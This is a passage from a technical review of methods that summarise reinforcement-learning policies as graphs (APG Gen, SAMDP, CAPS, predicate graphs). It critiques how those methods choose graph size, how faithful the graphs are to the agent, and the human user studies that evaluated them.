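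The compression is impressive, but all the worlds come from one family. Topin and Veloso also constrained the worlds so that the expected number of actions to the finish was within 10% of twice the number of items, because this let them compute the optimal policy in a reasonable time. They conclude that the size of a graph depends more on the number of actions needed than on the number of states, but the test can't fully separate the two, since both increased with the number of items. A clearer test would keep the number of items fixed and vary only the length of the task.

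The constraint also implies a minimum size for exact graphs. With 30 items, the expected number of actions is at least 54, so some state is at least 54 actions from the finish. In a deterministic world, a run from that state passes through states with 54, 53 and so on down to one action left. If every arrow has probability 1, all states in a node have the same number of actions left, so the graph needs at least 54 nodes. For eight items, the minimum is 15, which fits the published example.

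This minimum grows in proportion to the number of items, so a node count that grows more slowly will eventually fall below it. The graph would then have to merge states with different numbers of actions left, as the three-node workshop graph does, and some of its arrows would become misleading.

In other environments the graphs could be very large, because APG Gen can make up to 2^|F| splits for |F| features. Suppose a cleaning robot leaves its dock each morning and cleans whichever of ten rooms are dirty. Each dirty room adds three steps, with a reward of −1 per step, and all combinations of dirty rooms are equally common. Each room then has an importance of 3 · ½ = 1.5 in the "leave dock" group, regardless of how many other rooms the algorithm has already split on. At a threshold of 1, the algorithm splits on all ten rooms and produces 1,024 nodes for this one action, although a person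 could summarize the behavior as cleaning the dirty rooms.

The test worlds are less prone to this because every useful item helps make the same final product, so runs from different starting states tend to join the same route.

### Thresholds, ranges and vocabularies

In every method, someone makes a choice that affects the size of the graph, though not always by choosing the size itself.

| Method | What someone chooses | Effect on the number of nodes |
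|---|---|---|
| APG Gen | an importance threshold | a lower threshold generally gives more nodes, but the number isn't known in advance |
| SAMDP | a range of 15 to 25 clusters | always within the range |
| CAPS | a tree height, or a penalty in a score | the height determines the number |
| Predicate graphs | the predicates | the predicates set a maximum, and the recorded runs determine how much of it is used |
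| SIA | the number of levels and trends | these set a maximum for each measurement |

The advantage of a threshold is that a complicated policy gets a larger graph than a simple one. Topin and Veloso's rule also adjusts to the scale of the rewards, because it sets the threshold to a difference between action values. The disadvantage is that the graph can be too large to read. Raising the threshold shrinks the graph only up to a point, because APG Gen always keeps at least one node for each action in the record.

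A fixed range guarantees a readable number of nodes, but the right number may lie outside it. Baram and colleagues also limit the arrows in the SAMDP, perhaps unintentionally, by deleting every arrow with a probability below 0.1. This leaves at most ten arrows per node, so a graph with 25 nodes has at most 250 arrows instead of 600.

With predicates, choosing the size of a summary also means choosing what it describes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use predicates partly because they turn a complex state space into a finite number of states, but each additional yes-or-no predicate can double that number. SIA gives users finer control because they can describe a measurement more coarsely instead of dropping it. Three levels allow 27 nodes per measurement, five allow 45 and seven allow 63.

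CAPS gives the user the most direct control, through the height of its cluster tree. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers can learn more about an agent by looking at several levels than at one. But the chosen height applies to the whole tree, so getting more detail about one critical node may also split nodes elsewhere in the graph, and their number can double with each level.

### The CAPS score

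For users who don't want to choose a height themselves, McCalmone and colleagues choose the one with the lowest score:

score = value error + mean action entropy + α · |C|

Here |C| is the number of clusters and α is the penalty for each one. The mean action entropy is the average, over all clusters, of how unpredictable the agent's action is within a cluster. The value error is the average over all clusters c of

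(V(c) − V̂(c))², where V̂(c) = γ Σ P(c, c′) · V(c′), summing over all clusters c′

V(c) is the average value of the states in c, and V̂(c) is an estimate of that average based on the arrows out of c. In McCalmone and colleagues' tests, both the value error and the entropy fell as the graphs grew. Without the penalty, the largest graph would therefore tend to score best.

The following numbers are invented to show how the score chooses between two heights:

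| | Height 4 | Height 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 6 | 10 |
| Value error | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mean action entropy | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Score with α = 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Score with α = 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The method selects the larger graph if α is below 0.1 and the smaller one if α is above 0.1. McCalmone and colleagues call the selected graph optimal, but it is optimal only for a particular α, and they didn't report which value they used in their original paper.

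Choosing α is difficult because the three terms have different units. The value error is in squared units of reward, the entropy is in units of information, and the last term counts clusters. Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change the best policy, but it changes the value errors in the table to 50 and 30. The larger graph then scores better for any α up to about 5. Rewards in the CAPS test environments differ by more than a factor of 10. In blackjack they range from −1 to 1, while in Cliffworld, where an agent walks along the edge of a cliff, a fall gives a reward of −100. The same α could therefore be a heavy penalty in one environment and a negligible one in the other.

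Baram and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing their value error by the overall size of the values, which cancels out the scale of the rewards, and by ranking the graphs on each criterion separately instead of adding the criteria up.

### The missing reward

A more serious problem is that the printed formula for V̂(c) leaves out the reward for the move itself, which a state's value includes. So if every step gives a reward of −1, an exact graph has a value error of 1 instead of 0.

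This can change which graph scores best. In the four-node workshop graph, the nodes lead from one to the next and have values of −3, −2, −1 and 0. Without the reward, the estimates are −2, −1, 0 and 0. Three of the four are off by 1, so the value error is 3/4.

In the three-node graph, "make 4" has an average value of −2. Half of its moves lead to "make 3", which has a value of −2, and half to "make 1", which has a value of 0, so the estimate is −1 and is off by 1. The estimate for "make 3" looks perfect because "make 3" leads back to "make 4", which has the same value. The estimate for "make 1" is correct, and the value error is 1/3.

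| Value error | Three nodes | Four nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as printed | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Formula with the reward | 1/3 | 0 |

The action entropy is 0 in both graphs because every node has a single action. The printed formula therefore gives the misleading three-node graph a better score whatever the penalty. With the reward included, the exact graph scores better for any α below 1/3. McCalmone and colleagues took the idea for this term from the SAMDP's value error, which does include rewards, so the omission may be a misprint. If their program also leaves out the reward, its choice of graph is unreliable.

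A smaller flaw is that the entropy term weights every cluster equally, regardless of how many states it contains. Suppose a graph has one cluster in which the agent takes two actions equally often, with an entropy of 0.69, and one in which it always takes the same action, with an entropy of 0. The mean is 0.35. Splitting the second cluster into three lowers the mean to 0.17, even though the agent's actions are no clearer. Weighting each cluster by its number of states would prevent this.

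### Leaving the choice open

Another option is to compare graphs on accuracy and size separately instead of adding the two together. A graph is dominated if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The graphs that are not dominated form the Pareto frontier, and a user can choose from these without anyone setting α.

*Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) plots such a frontier for an agent that learns to navigate a grid while an algorithm divides the grid's states into finer and finer groups. The agent reached a 99% success rate before the groups reached their finest level. The two largest abstractions did no better than smaller ones, so they were not on the frontier. This abstraction helps the agent learn but doesn't explain it, so a frontier for policy summaries would need to measure accuracy instead of success rate.

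In the workshop, the four-node graph dominates the graph with a node for each of the eight unfinished states, because both are exact and the four-node graph is smaller. The three-node graph has misleading arrows but stays on the frontier because it is smaller still. A frontier removes wasteful graphs but doesn't determine how much accuracy a reader should give up for a simpler picture.

### Minimum description length

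A more principled way to balance size and accuracy is to measure both in bits. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, prefers the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. For a policy graph G and a record D of the agent's runs, the total length is

L(G) + L(D | G)

L(G) is the number of bits needed to write down the graph, including its nodes, arrows, probabilities and, optionally, labels. L(D | G) is the number of bits needed to write down the runs for someone who already has the graph. An event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a move with probability 1 takes no bits and a move with probability 1/2 takes one.

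Suppose every run in the workshop starts with nothing. The four-node graph determines the whole run, so recording the run takes no extra bits. In the three-node graph, the agent leaves "make 4" twice per run, and recording which of the two arrows it took takes one bit each time, or two bits per run. If the four-node graph takes 10 more bits to write down (an invented figure), the two graphs tie after five runs. MDL selects the three-node graph for fewer runs and the four-node graph for more.

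The record has to include the agent's actions as well as its moves between nodes. Otherwise a graph with a single node would always score best, because the next node would always be the same. With the actions included, a single-node graph takes 6 bits per run. "Make 4" accounts for half of the actions and takes one bit each time, while "make 3" and "make 1" account for a quarter each and take two bits each time.

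Unlike the CAPS score, MDL needs no α and does not depend on the scale of the rewards. It also penalises both arrows and nodes. A common rule adds ½ log₂ n bits for each probability estimated from n observations. For a node with 50 entries and three arrows, this adds about 5.6 bits, because only two probabilities are estimated and the third follows from them.

Baram and colleagues cite MDL as the inspiration for their criteria but don't calculate a description length. They say they measure how simple the grouping of states is rather than how many parameters the model has. Their entropy criterion is close to L(D | G) because it sums the uncertainty about the next cluster, giving larger clusters more weight. They replace L(G) with measures of how compact the clusters are and how long the agent stays in them. Those measures aren't in bits, so Baram and colleagues still need a way to combine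 them.

One drawback of MDL is that its result depends on the notation used for the graph, because a more efficient notation needs fewer bits for each extra node. Another is that the best graph tends to grow as more runs are recorded. Over 10,000 runs, a distinction that saves only 0.01 bits per run saves 100 bits in total, which is more than enough to justify a 10-bit node. More data justify a more detailed model, but they don't make the larger diagram easier for a person to read.

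A count of bits also doesn't reflect how serious a behavior's consequences are. Including a rare mistake that destroys a robot may save no more bits than including a rare detour that adds one step, though a reader would much rather know about the mistake.

A summary meant for people should be no larger than they can use. The SAMDP researchers based their range of 15 to 25 clusters on their own impressions. McCalmone and colleagues also measured how well other people understood CAPS graphs of different sizes.

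## How faithful a summary is to the policy and its environment

The three-node graph of the workshop, which APG Gen builds at a threshold of 1, has one node for each action the agent takes. It gives the correct next action in all eight unfinished states, but it also contains a loop from "make 4" to "make 3" and back. The agent goes round this loop at most once per run, while someone following the arrows can go round it any number of times.

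The loop makes the task look longer than it is. Let T₄, T₃ and T₁ be the expected number of steps to the finish from the "make 4", "make 3" and "make 1" nodes. The arrows give

T₁ = 1

T₃ = 1 + T₄

T₄ = 1 + ½T₃ + ½T₁

Substituting the first two lines into the last gives T₄ = 2 + ½T₄, so T₄ = 4. The real agent needs four steps from 0000 and 0100 and two steps from 0010 and 0110, which is an average of 3. The error is larger for "make 3", where the graph gives five steps and the agent needs three. (If every run starts with nothing, the graph's average of 4 happens to be right.)

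Whether the three-node graph is faithful depends on the measure. Researchers have used at least five, and the table shows the graph's result on each, with all eight unfinished states counted equally. The four-node graph is perfect on all of them.

| Measure | Result for the three-node graph |
|---|---|
| Agreement on the next action | 100% |
| Prediction several steps ahead | 75% one step ahead, 56% three steps ahead |
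| Value error | 79% (0% is perfect) |
| Relevant features identified correctly | 87.5% |
| Return of a surrogate agent | the same as the original agent's |

The reliability of an intention, from the section on predicates, doesn't measure faithfulness because it is calculated from the graph alone, without comparing the graph with the agent.

### Agreement on the next action

The simplest measure is the share of the agent's steps on which the graph gives the same action:

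agreement = (number of steps t with aₜ = g(sₜ)) / (number of steps)

Here aₜ is the agent's action and g(sₜ) is the action in the node that contains state sₜ. McCalmone and colleagues call this fidelity and use it to compare CAPS with APG Gen and the SAMDP. They tested the methods on blackjack, Cliffworld, Cartpole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. In each environment, they simulated about 2,000 steps and averaged the results over ten graphs per method. CAPS did better than the other two methods, or about as well, in every environment except Cliffworld, a gridworld, where APG Gen did better.

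Their explanation is that the agent in the gridworld is so nearly deterministic that APG Gen can memorise its actions. This is almost inevitable because the algorithm starts by sorting the record by action. Every node therefore has a single action, and for a deterministic policy the agreement on recorded states is 100% at any threshold. The measure can then detect mistakes only in states missing from the record. The Cliffworld agent goes up, then right along the edge of the cliff, then down to the goal, so even a short record probably contains most of the states it visits.

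In the other environments, the comparison puts APG Gen at a disadvantage. Its published version is not suited to policies that randomise, as these agents' policies do, or to continuous measurements, which three of the environments have. APG Gen's table also has no entry for a state missing from the record, whereas CAPS can place a new state in one of its regions. The scores therefore depend partly on how the test treats missing states.

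McCalmone and colleagues also found similar agreement for CAPS graphs of agents trained with a second algorithm. They conclude that CAPS doesn't depend on how the agent learned, but two algorithms are too few to establish that.

When a policy randomises, even a perfect graph can't reach 100% agreement with the agent's actions. Suppose the agent takes one action with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4 in every state of a node. A graph that always gives the more common action agrees on 60% of steps, while one that draws its action from the correct probabilities agrees on only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, although it describes the policy exactly. A low score can therefore mean a bad graph or an unpredictable agent. Comparing the graph's action probabilities with the policy's would distinguish the two.

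The measure also weights every step equally. A graph with 99% agreement over 2,000 steps is wrong on 20 of them. In Cliffworld, those 20 errors matter much more if they occur next to the cliff than if they occur where a wrong move only wastes a little time.

### Predicting several steps ahead

Agreement on the next action doesn't use the arrows, so testing them requires predictions further ahead. For a graph with one action per node, the predicted probability of an action after n steps is

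P(a after n steps from s) = Σ Pⁿ(c(s), c), summing over all nodes c with action a

where c(s) is the node that contains s, and Pⁿ is the matrix of arrow probabilities multiplied by itself n times. One way to score the prediction is its overlap with the true distribution. For each action, take the smaller of the predicted and true probabilities, then add these up. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

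The next table shows the three-node graph's predictions from "make 4" and what the agent does from two of the states in that node. "Finished" counts as an action.

| Steps ahead | Prediction | From 0000 | Overlap | From 0010 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | make 4 | make 4 | 1 | make 4 | 1 |
| 1 | ½ make 3, ½ make 1 | make 3 | ½ | make 1 | ½ |
| 2 | ½ make 4, ½ finished | make 4 | ½ | finished | ½ |
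| 3 | ¼ make 3, ¼ make 1, ½ finished | make 1 | ¼ | finished | ½ |
| 4 | ¼ make 4, ¾ finished | finished | ¾ | finished | ¾ |

The overlap rises again at four steps because most of the predicted runs have finished by then. A graph can therefore score well on a long-horizon test even if all its predictions before the end of the run are wrong.

Averaging over starting states before comparing can hide the error too. If half of the runs start in 0000 and half in 0010, then one step later half of them make item 3 and half make item 1, as predicted. The two-step prediction also matches the average, and the first discrepancy appears at three steps. The comparison therefore has to be made separately for each starting state.

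Topin and Veloso tested this kind of prediction in worlds with 15 items and 32,768 states. The records covered half of the unfinished states. For each setting, they generated 100 worlds, predicted the agent's actions in 1,000 runs per world and compared the predictions with the true distributions. They describe their score as the portion of actions on which the two distributions agree, probably an overlap like the one above.

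In deterministic worlds, the predictions were consistently correct. In the two stochastic settings, where the agent has some chance of keeping each item it uses, accuracy fell steadily as the horizon grew. Topin and Veloso attribute the decline to averaging the arrow probabilities over the states in a node, as happens when a node isn't lumpable. Accuracy didn't drop suddenly, so they consider it reasonable to assume that the next node depends only on the current one.

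Small errors at each arrow would produce a steady decline in overlap. If each step lost 2% of the remaining overlap, about 82% would be left after ten steps and 55% after thirty. Runs in this test's worlds take 27 to 33 actions on average, so a graph that is good enough for the next few actions could still describe a whole run poorly.

Even a perfect overlap at every horizon doesn't show that the graph gets sequences right, as in the earlier example with two turns. Scoring the whole run avoids this problem. A common choice is the average log-likelihood,

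(1/N) Σ log P(aₜ, cₜ₊₁ | cₜ)

which is higher when the graph gives higher probabilities to the actions and moves that really occurred.

This score has its own flaw, which is that log-likelihoods are hard to compare between graphs with different nodes. With fewer predicates there are fewer possible next nodes, so the next node is easier to predict. The Barcelona group encountered this problem in Overcooked, where they built graphs from four sets of predicates, each with more information about the partner than the last. The recorded runs had the highest log-likelihood under the graph built from the smallest set, although in one kitchen a surrogate needed to know where the partner was to do well.

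### Value error

If the arrows include rewards, one can calculate the value of each node from the graph and compare it with the agent's value function. For a SAMDP, a node's value is

v(i) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · (Rᵢⱼ + γ^kᵢⱼ · v(j))

where Rᵢⱼ is the average reward of the skill that leads from node i to node j, and kᵢⱼ is its average length. Zahavy and colleagues write the solution for all nodes at once as

v = (I + γᵏP)⁻¹ r

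where I is the identity matrix and r lists the expected reward from each node. Baram and colleagues print the same formula. The plus sign should be a minus. By the Bellman equation, the values satisfy v = r + γᵏPv, and moving the last term to the left gives (I − γᵏP)v = r.

The sign makes a large difference. For a single node that leads back to itself after one step, with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the correct value is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, but the printed formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 0.53. Both papers report that the graph's values were close to the network's, which would be very unlikely with the plus sign, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

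The value error is the distance between the two sets of values, relative to the size of the correct ones:

value error = ‖v − v_graph‖ / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. In the three-node workshop graph, the nodes "make 4", "make 3" and "make 1" have average values of −2, −2 and 0. Solving the graph gives −3, −4 and 0 instead, so the error is √5 / √8, or about 0.79.

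A check that looks only one arrow ahead, like the one in the CAPS score, finds much less error than solving the whole graph, which lets the error build up around the loop. Even with the missing reward restored, the one-arrow check gives the right value for "make 4" and is off by only 1 for "make 3", because it uses the correct value of the next node.

The close match for the Atari graphs is weaker evidence than it seems. The true values of these policies are unknown, so Zahavy and colleagues compare the graph's values with the network's estimates, averaged over each cluster. They also used those estimates as one of the three numbers for forming the clusters, and value error as one of the four criteria for choosing among the candidate graphs. A more independent test would compare the graph's values with the rewards the agent earns in new runs.

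A value error of zero doesn't guarantee correct moves either. The merged graph of the two corridors has exactly the right values but makes the turn look random.

Zahavy and colleagues also compared their chosen graph with 10,000 graphs made from random clusters. None of the random graphs scored better on any of the four criteria. This shows that not just any grouping would do, but random groups are easy to beat because they separate consecutive frames. With 20 random clusters of equal size, an agent leaving one cluster enters each of the other 19 with a probability of about 0.05, so every arrow would fall below the researchers' usual cutoff of 0.1 for deleting arrows. Clusters made by cutting each run into consecutive stretches, or by grouping similar screens, would be harder to beat.

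Zahavy and colleagues also ran two checks based on rewards. For the first, they used the node values to find the best exit from each node, which is the one with the highest Rᵢⱼ + γ^kᵢⱼ · v(j). In most nodes, the agent took this exit more often in runs with higher scores. For the second check, they found the best exits from one set of runs and compared them with the moves in another set. The exits resembled the moves in the highest-scoring runs more than those in the lowest-scoring ones. The graph therefore appears to contain some information about which runs are going well.

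### Stopping bad runs early

Zahavy and colleagues put this information to use in a test they call the eject button. The idea is that a person or another program could take over from an agent that is about to do badly. The test works as follows:

1. Build a SAMDP from 100 runs.
2. Take the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring of these runs, and estimate separate arrow probabilities for each group, T⁺ and T⁻.
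3. In each of 60 new runs, assign every state to the nearest node as the agent plays.
4. Stop the run once its moves so far are more likely under T⁻ than under T⁺.

| Game | Average score of all runs | Average score of runs not stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The second average is higher only because it leaves out the runs that the test stopped. Both papers describe the difference as a performance gain, but the agent plays no better than before. Suppose five runs would score 100 and five would score 500, for an average of 300. If the test stops four of the low-scoring runs, the remaining six average about 433. Performance would improve only if someone took over the stopped runs and scored more than the agent would have.

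The test shows that moves between nodes can help predict bad runs, clearly in Breakout and Seaquest but hardly at all in Pacman. It doesn't show how early the prediction comes. If the test stops a run only after the agent has lost most of its lives, stopping it helps little. Zahavy and colleagues also don't report how many runs they stopped. They don't compare the graph with a simpler rule, such as stopping runs whose score is low for the time played, so it is unclear how much the graph adds.

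### Identifying the relevant features

APG Gen also lists the features that are relevant in each state, and this list can be right or wrong independently of the predicted actions. Topin and Veloso measure the share of features that the algorithm classifies correctly as important or unimportant:

accuracy = (number of correct classifications) / (number of states × number of features)

They again used 100 worlds with 15 items and tested 1,000 states in each. With a record of 10% of the unfinished states, over 93% of classifications were correct. With 80% of the states, the figure was 98.7% in both deterministic and stochastic worlds. They suspect that the remaining errors come from choosing one split at a time, since an early split affects all later ones.

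The first result is impressive for such a small record, but the percentages measure accuracy on single features. With 15 features per state, 93% accuracy means an average of about one wrong feature per explanation. If errors were independent, about a third of the explanations would be completely correct at 93% accuracy, and about 82% at 98.7%.

Accuracy can also be high when most features don't matter. In the workshop, the four-node graph has one relevant feature, item 3, in the four states where the agent makes item 4, and none in the other four states. The three-node graph has no relevant features, so it misses item 3 in all four states where it matters. It is still correct about the other 28 of the 32 combinations of state and feature, so its accuracy is 87.5%. Separately reporting how many of the relevant features the algorithm finds would reveal the problem, because here it finds none.

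The result also depends on which features count as truly important. Topin and Veloso say only that they computed the correct answers for each world. If they did so by applying the same importance measure to a complete record, the test shows that the explanations are stable when data are missing, but it would not detect features that the measure overlooks, such as the colours of the key and the lock, which matter only together.

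### Letting the graph play

At each step, a surrogate agent finds the graph node that matches the current state and takes an action from it. If the surrogate earns about as much reward as the original agent, the graph has presumably captured the decisions that matter for the reward. Tormos and colleagues consider it vital that the surrogate closely imitate the original agent, because this confirms that the graph represents the agent reliably.

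This test takes the consequences of mistakes into account, unlike agreement on the next action, so a graph that is wrong only at the edge of the cliff will do badly. But the test still doesn't check the graph's arrows, because the environment supplies the next state. In the workshop, a surrogate using the three-node graph finishes from 0000 in four steps, as the original agent does, and never goes round the loop twice.

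Climent and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in Cartpole, after adding two predicates missing from their first graphs. They trained 105 agents for 10,000 to 70,000 steps and built a graph for each. They then compared five ways of choosing actions, counting a run as successful if the pole stayed up for 200 steps.

| Who chooses each action | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 78.65% |
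| Surrogate | 78.16% |
| Original agent or surrogate, at random | 72.95% |
| Original agent or a random action, at random | 5.54% |
| A random action | 0% |

The evaluation included mixtures that switch between the original policy and the surrogate, because two policies can often choose different actions and still follow compatible strategies. If the two strategies are compatible, switching should do little harm. Switching between the original policy and random actions is disastrous, so the test can detect an incompatible policy.

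The agent and the surrogate each succeed about 78% of the time alone, but a mixture of the two succeeds 73% of the time, so their actions probably sometimes conflict. The surrogates also fail more often than the original agents between steps 25 and 50, which Climent and colleagues attribute to the coarse predicates. Since the overall success rates of agents and surrogates are almost equal, the surrogates must fail less often later.

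Other measurements by the Barcelona group confirm that similarly successful agents can behave differently. The correlation between the original agents and the surrogates was 0.55 for the movement of the pole but only 0.26 for the movement of the cart. The surrogates apparently keep the pole up about as often as the original agents but move the cart differently.

The group also tested surrogates in five Overcooked kitchens. For each kitchen, they built graphs from 1,500 runs of the original agent and ran each surrogate 500 times. A greedy surrogate takes the most common action in the current node, while a stochastic one samples an action from the recorded probabilities.

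In two kitchens, one with a simple layout and one where each cook could make and serve soup without help, the greedy surrogates consistently earned more than the original agents, but the stochastic ones didn't. In a third kitchen, where the cooks have to keep out of each other's way, the greedy surrogates failed and the stochastic ones did almost as well as the originals. This may be because a cook that always reacts in the same way can block its partner indefinitely.

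A surrogate that does better than the agent isn't a faithful copy. Suppose the workshop agent makes item 2 by mistake one time in ten in state 0011. Its average return from 0000 is −3.4. A greedy surrogate never makes the mistake and earns −3, so it looks like an improvement, but it omits the flaw a user would most want to know about. The group concludes that stochastic graphs are the safer basis for explanations. When returns are used to measure fidelity, a return higher than the agent's should count against the graph just as a lower one does.

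In the Overcooked tests, adding a predicate for the partner's position gave higher or more consistent scores in several kitchens. The surrogates could do well without it in most of them, but they needed it to get good results in the divided kitchen, where neither cook can make and serve soup alone.

This suggests that the original agent's choices in the divided kitchen depend on where its partner is. But the partner's position could also be a proxy for something else the predicates leave out, such as whether an onion is about to arrive on the counter, and the returns alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

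### States missing from the record

All five measures depend on which states the test includes. The ten predicates in the Overcooked surrogate tests allow 37,324,800 combinations, and a record of 600,000 steps can contain at most 1.6% of them. Many of the others may be impossible or very unusual, so that percentage doesn't show how often a surrogate will be given a combination that isn't in the record.

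When a surrogate reaches a combination of predicate values that isn't in the graph, it uses a node that differs in only one predicate, or acts at random if there is no such node. Its return therefore reflects these fallback rules as well as the graph. Most greedy surrogates met few new combinations and spent little time in them. Stochastic surrogates met more, because they sometimes take less common actions and reach states the original agent rarely visited. A surrogate is more likely to choose badly in those states, so errors can compound. Agreement measured along the original agent's route doesn't include this effect.

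The Good-Turing estimate of how often new states will appear is the number of combinations recorded exactly once divided by the total number of steps. If 6,000 combinations occur exactly once in 600,000 steps, about 1% of future steps should lead to a new one. The estimate is rough because the steps in a run aren't independent, and it applies only if the agent continues to work under the same conditions.

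A poor graph can have a high coverage rate. A graph with a single node covers every state, and any coarse set of predicates puts new states into existing nodes. In the workshop, a graph that ignores item 3 has a node for 0010 even if the record contains only 0000. It gives the right action for 0010, making item 4, but then predicts that the agent will make item 3 next, when the agent actually makes item 1.

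Small records may also work less well in real use than they did for Topin and Veloso. Their runs start in random unfinished states, so the records contain states from all over the environment. An agent that always starts in the same place leaves whole regions unrecorded, and it may enter those regions when something goes wrong. Rare events cause a similar problem. If a sensor fails in one run out of 1,000, there is a 22% chance that 1,500 independent runs include no failure. The graph could then score perfectly on every measure of fidelity on those runs and still contain nothing about how the agent behaves when the sensor fails.

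### Behaviour and reasons

Suppose one workshop agent works out each action from the list of prerequisites, and another has memorised the right action for each of the eight unfinished states. They act identically, so graphs built from their moves are identical and score the same on agreement, prediction and surrogate return. The graph describes both agents' behaviour faithfully, but it can't show which of them uses the prerequisites.

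Tormos and colleagues see an advantage in policy graphs assuming nothing about the agent's internal model. The disadvantage is that the graph contains no evidence about that model. If the graph's answer to a "why" question is that item 3 was missing, this may be the agent's reason, but the recorded moves alone don't establish that.

Climent and colleagues began testing surrogates because an answer can make sense to a person and still be unrelated to what the agent does. A successful surrogate rules out the worst version of this problem by showing that the graph's actions are good enough to do the task. However, the original network may choose its actions in a completely different way.

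Besides recorded moves, APG Gen needs the value function and the SAMDP needs the network's activations. Baram and colleagues claim that their agents learned a model of the game without being trained to do so, and they offer the SAMDP as a description of that model. The activations clearly contain information that helps to group states, but we can count moves between groups whether or not the network contains a model of those moves. If clusters based only on the screen image predicted the agent's moves equally well, the fit of the graph would be no evidence for an internal model.

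A more direct way to study why an agent acts as it does is to change one input and watch what happens. To check that item 2 doesn't matter in 0010, one can add it and see whether the agent still makes item 4 and then item 1. For the robot with the coloured key, one can change the lock's colour and see whether the robot swaps its key at the door. Such experiments show which inputs the behaviour depends on, but not how the network processes them. They work best when the changed state could occur in practice, because an agent's reaction to an impossible state may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

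## What people understand from a policy graph

The measures in the previous section compare a graph with an agent without involving readers. In a doctoral thesis on agents that learn from images, Huber (2024) says users need to understand an agent's strategy and know when to rely on it. Claims about policy graphs usually include at least four promises. The table shows how to test each one on the workshop agent that mistakenly makes item 2 one time in ten.

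| Promise | A question for the reader | Have researchers tested it with policy graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | What will the agent do when it has only item 4? | yes, in very simple environments |
| Grasping the strategy | Why does the agent make item 4 twice? | only in part |
| Spotting faults | Does the agent do anything wrong? | apparently not |
| Trusting to the right degree | When would you leave it alone, and when would you step in? | only through ratings |

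Success at one of these doesn't imply success at another. A reader who always names the agent's most common action is right nine times out of ten in state 0011 and never notices the mistake. Readers of the three-node workshop graph could score perfectly on a quiz about next actions while believing that the agent may go round the loop many times.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Madumal and co-authors, criticises APGs because they had not been tested with people. Topin and Veloso had judged interpretability by how slowly their graphs grow, but Madumal and co-authors argue that only experiments with people can show whether the graphs work. Topin and Veloso announced a user study in 2019 to compare ways of presenting APG explanations, but it doesn't seem to have been published. The developers of CAPS, a rival method, probably published the first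 test of an APG on human readers.

### Finding the node and the action

McCalmone and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them a still frame of the car in the Mountain Car environment. Depending on their group, workers also saw a CAPS graph, an APG, a SAMDP-style graph, or no graph. Those with a graph first chose the node that matched the frame. All workers then predicted the agent's next action. The researchers hand-picked three frames, showing the car on the left slope, at the bottom, and on the right slope, and used the same three for every group.

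Only workers with a strong record on the site could take part. A countdown kept them on the first question for at least 60 seconds and on the second for at least 30. One right answer raised their pay by half, and two doubled it. No worker belonged to more than one group.

| Graph | Answers | Right node | Right action | Both right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33 | – | 3% | – | 37 s |
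| APG | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% | 130 s |
| SAMDP style | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% | 115 s |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% | 114 s |

CAPS clearly did better than the SAMDP-style graph. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for getting both right is about 55% to 81% with CAPS and about 8% to 29% with the SAMDP-style graph.

The paper's abstract gives a larger contrast, 80% against 10%, based on the 20 slowest answers in each group. Of these, 16 were fully right with CAPS and two with the SAMDP-style graph. Among the faster answers, the shares were 16 of 26 (62%) and 5 of 25 (20%). McCalmone and colleagues write that workers who took longer answered better, except with the APG, but their results don't support this. The slowest workers with the SAMDP-style graph were fully right less often than that group as a whole, and the slowest with the APG chose the right action more often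 (40% compared with 28%). Selecting slow answers therefore raised the score for CAPS and lowered it for the SAMDP-style graph, its closest rival, so 70% against 16% is the fairer comparison.

The number of participants is also unclear. The original paper reports 120 workers, but its table contains 163 answers, and the journal version by Liu and colleagues reports 163 workers. If 120 people gave 163 answers, some answered more than once, and the reported p-values, all below 0.01, are too small. The gap between the methods is wide enough that their ranking probably holds either way.

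### Labels, hints and guesses

The nodes of the two rival graphs had no text labels. The SAMDP-style graph had pictures in its nodes, and 42% of its readers found the right node. Only one worker in 39 did so with the APG, as one might expect when the task is to match a picture of a car to a circle with no description. Topin and Veloso's feature descriptions could have served as labels, though rather technical ones. The study mostly shows that labels help people find the right node. Comparing the ways of grouping states would require giving all three graphs the same kind of label.

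Before the second question, the researchers told the workers which node was right, so the question tested only whether a worker could read an action off a known node. Of the ten CAPS readers who had chosen the wrong node, eight then chose the right action, compared with 32 of the 36 who had chosen the right node. With the SAMDP-style graph, 14 of the 26 who had chosen the wrong node then chose the right action, compared with 7 of the 19 who had chosen the right node. Nobody reveals the node outside a study, so the share of workers who got both answers right is the best guide to unaided use.

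The second question is more informative about the arrows because, with the hint, every reader knew where to look. CAPS readers still did far better, at 87% compared with 47% and 28%. Missing labels explain less of this gap, so the CAPS graph was probably easier to follow in other ways too.

The group without a graph is a misleading baseline. The car has three actions, so random guessing should be right about a third of the time, but only one of that group's 33 answers was correct. Presumably most workers expected the car to drive straight at the flag. A graph that only made people doubt this and guess at random would raise the score from 3% to about 33%. The APG's 28% is no better than random guessing, and the 47% for the SAMDP-style graph is only somewhat better. This weakens McCalmone and colleagues' conclusion that all three graphs help people understand the agent.

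Mountain Car is also simple, and a still image doesn't show the car's velocity, as Liu and colleagues concede. In the CAPS graph's starting node, the agent alternates between all three actions, so a reader who correctly names the most likely one may still be wrong about what the agent does next. The workers could see the graph the whole time, predicted only one action ahead, and weren't asked why the car first climbs the hill away from the goal.

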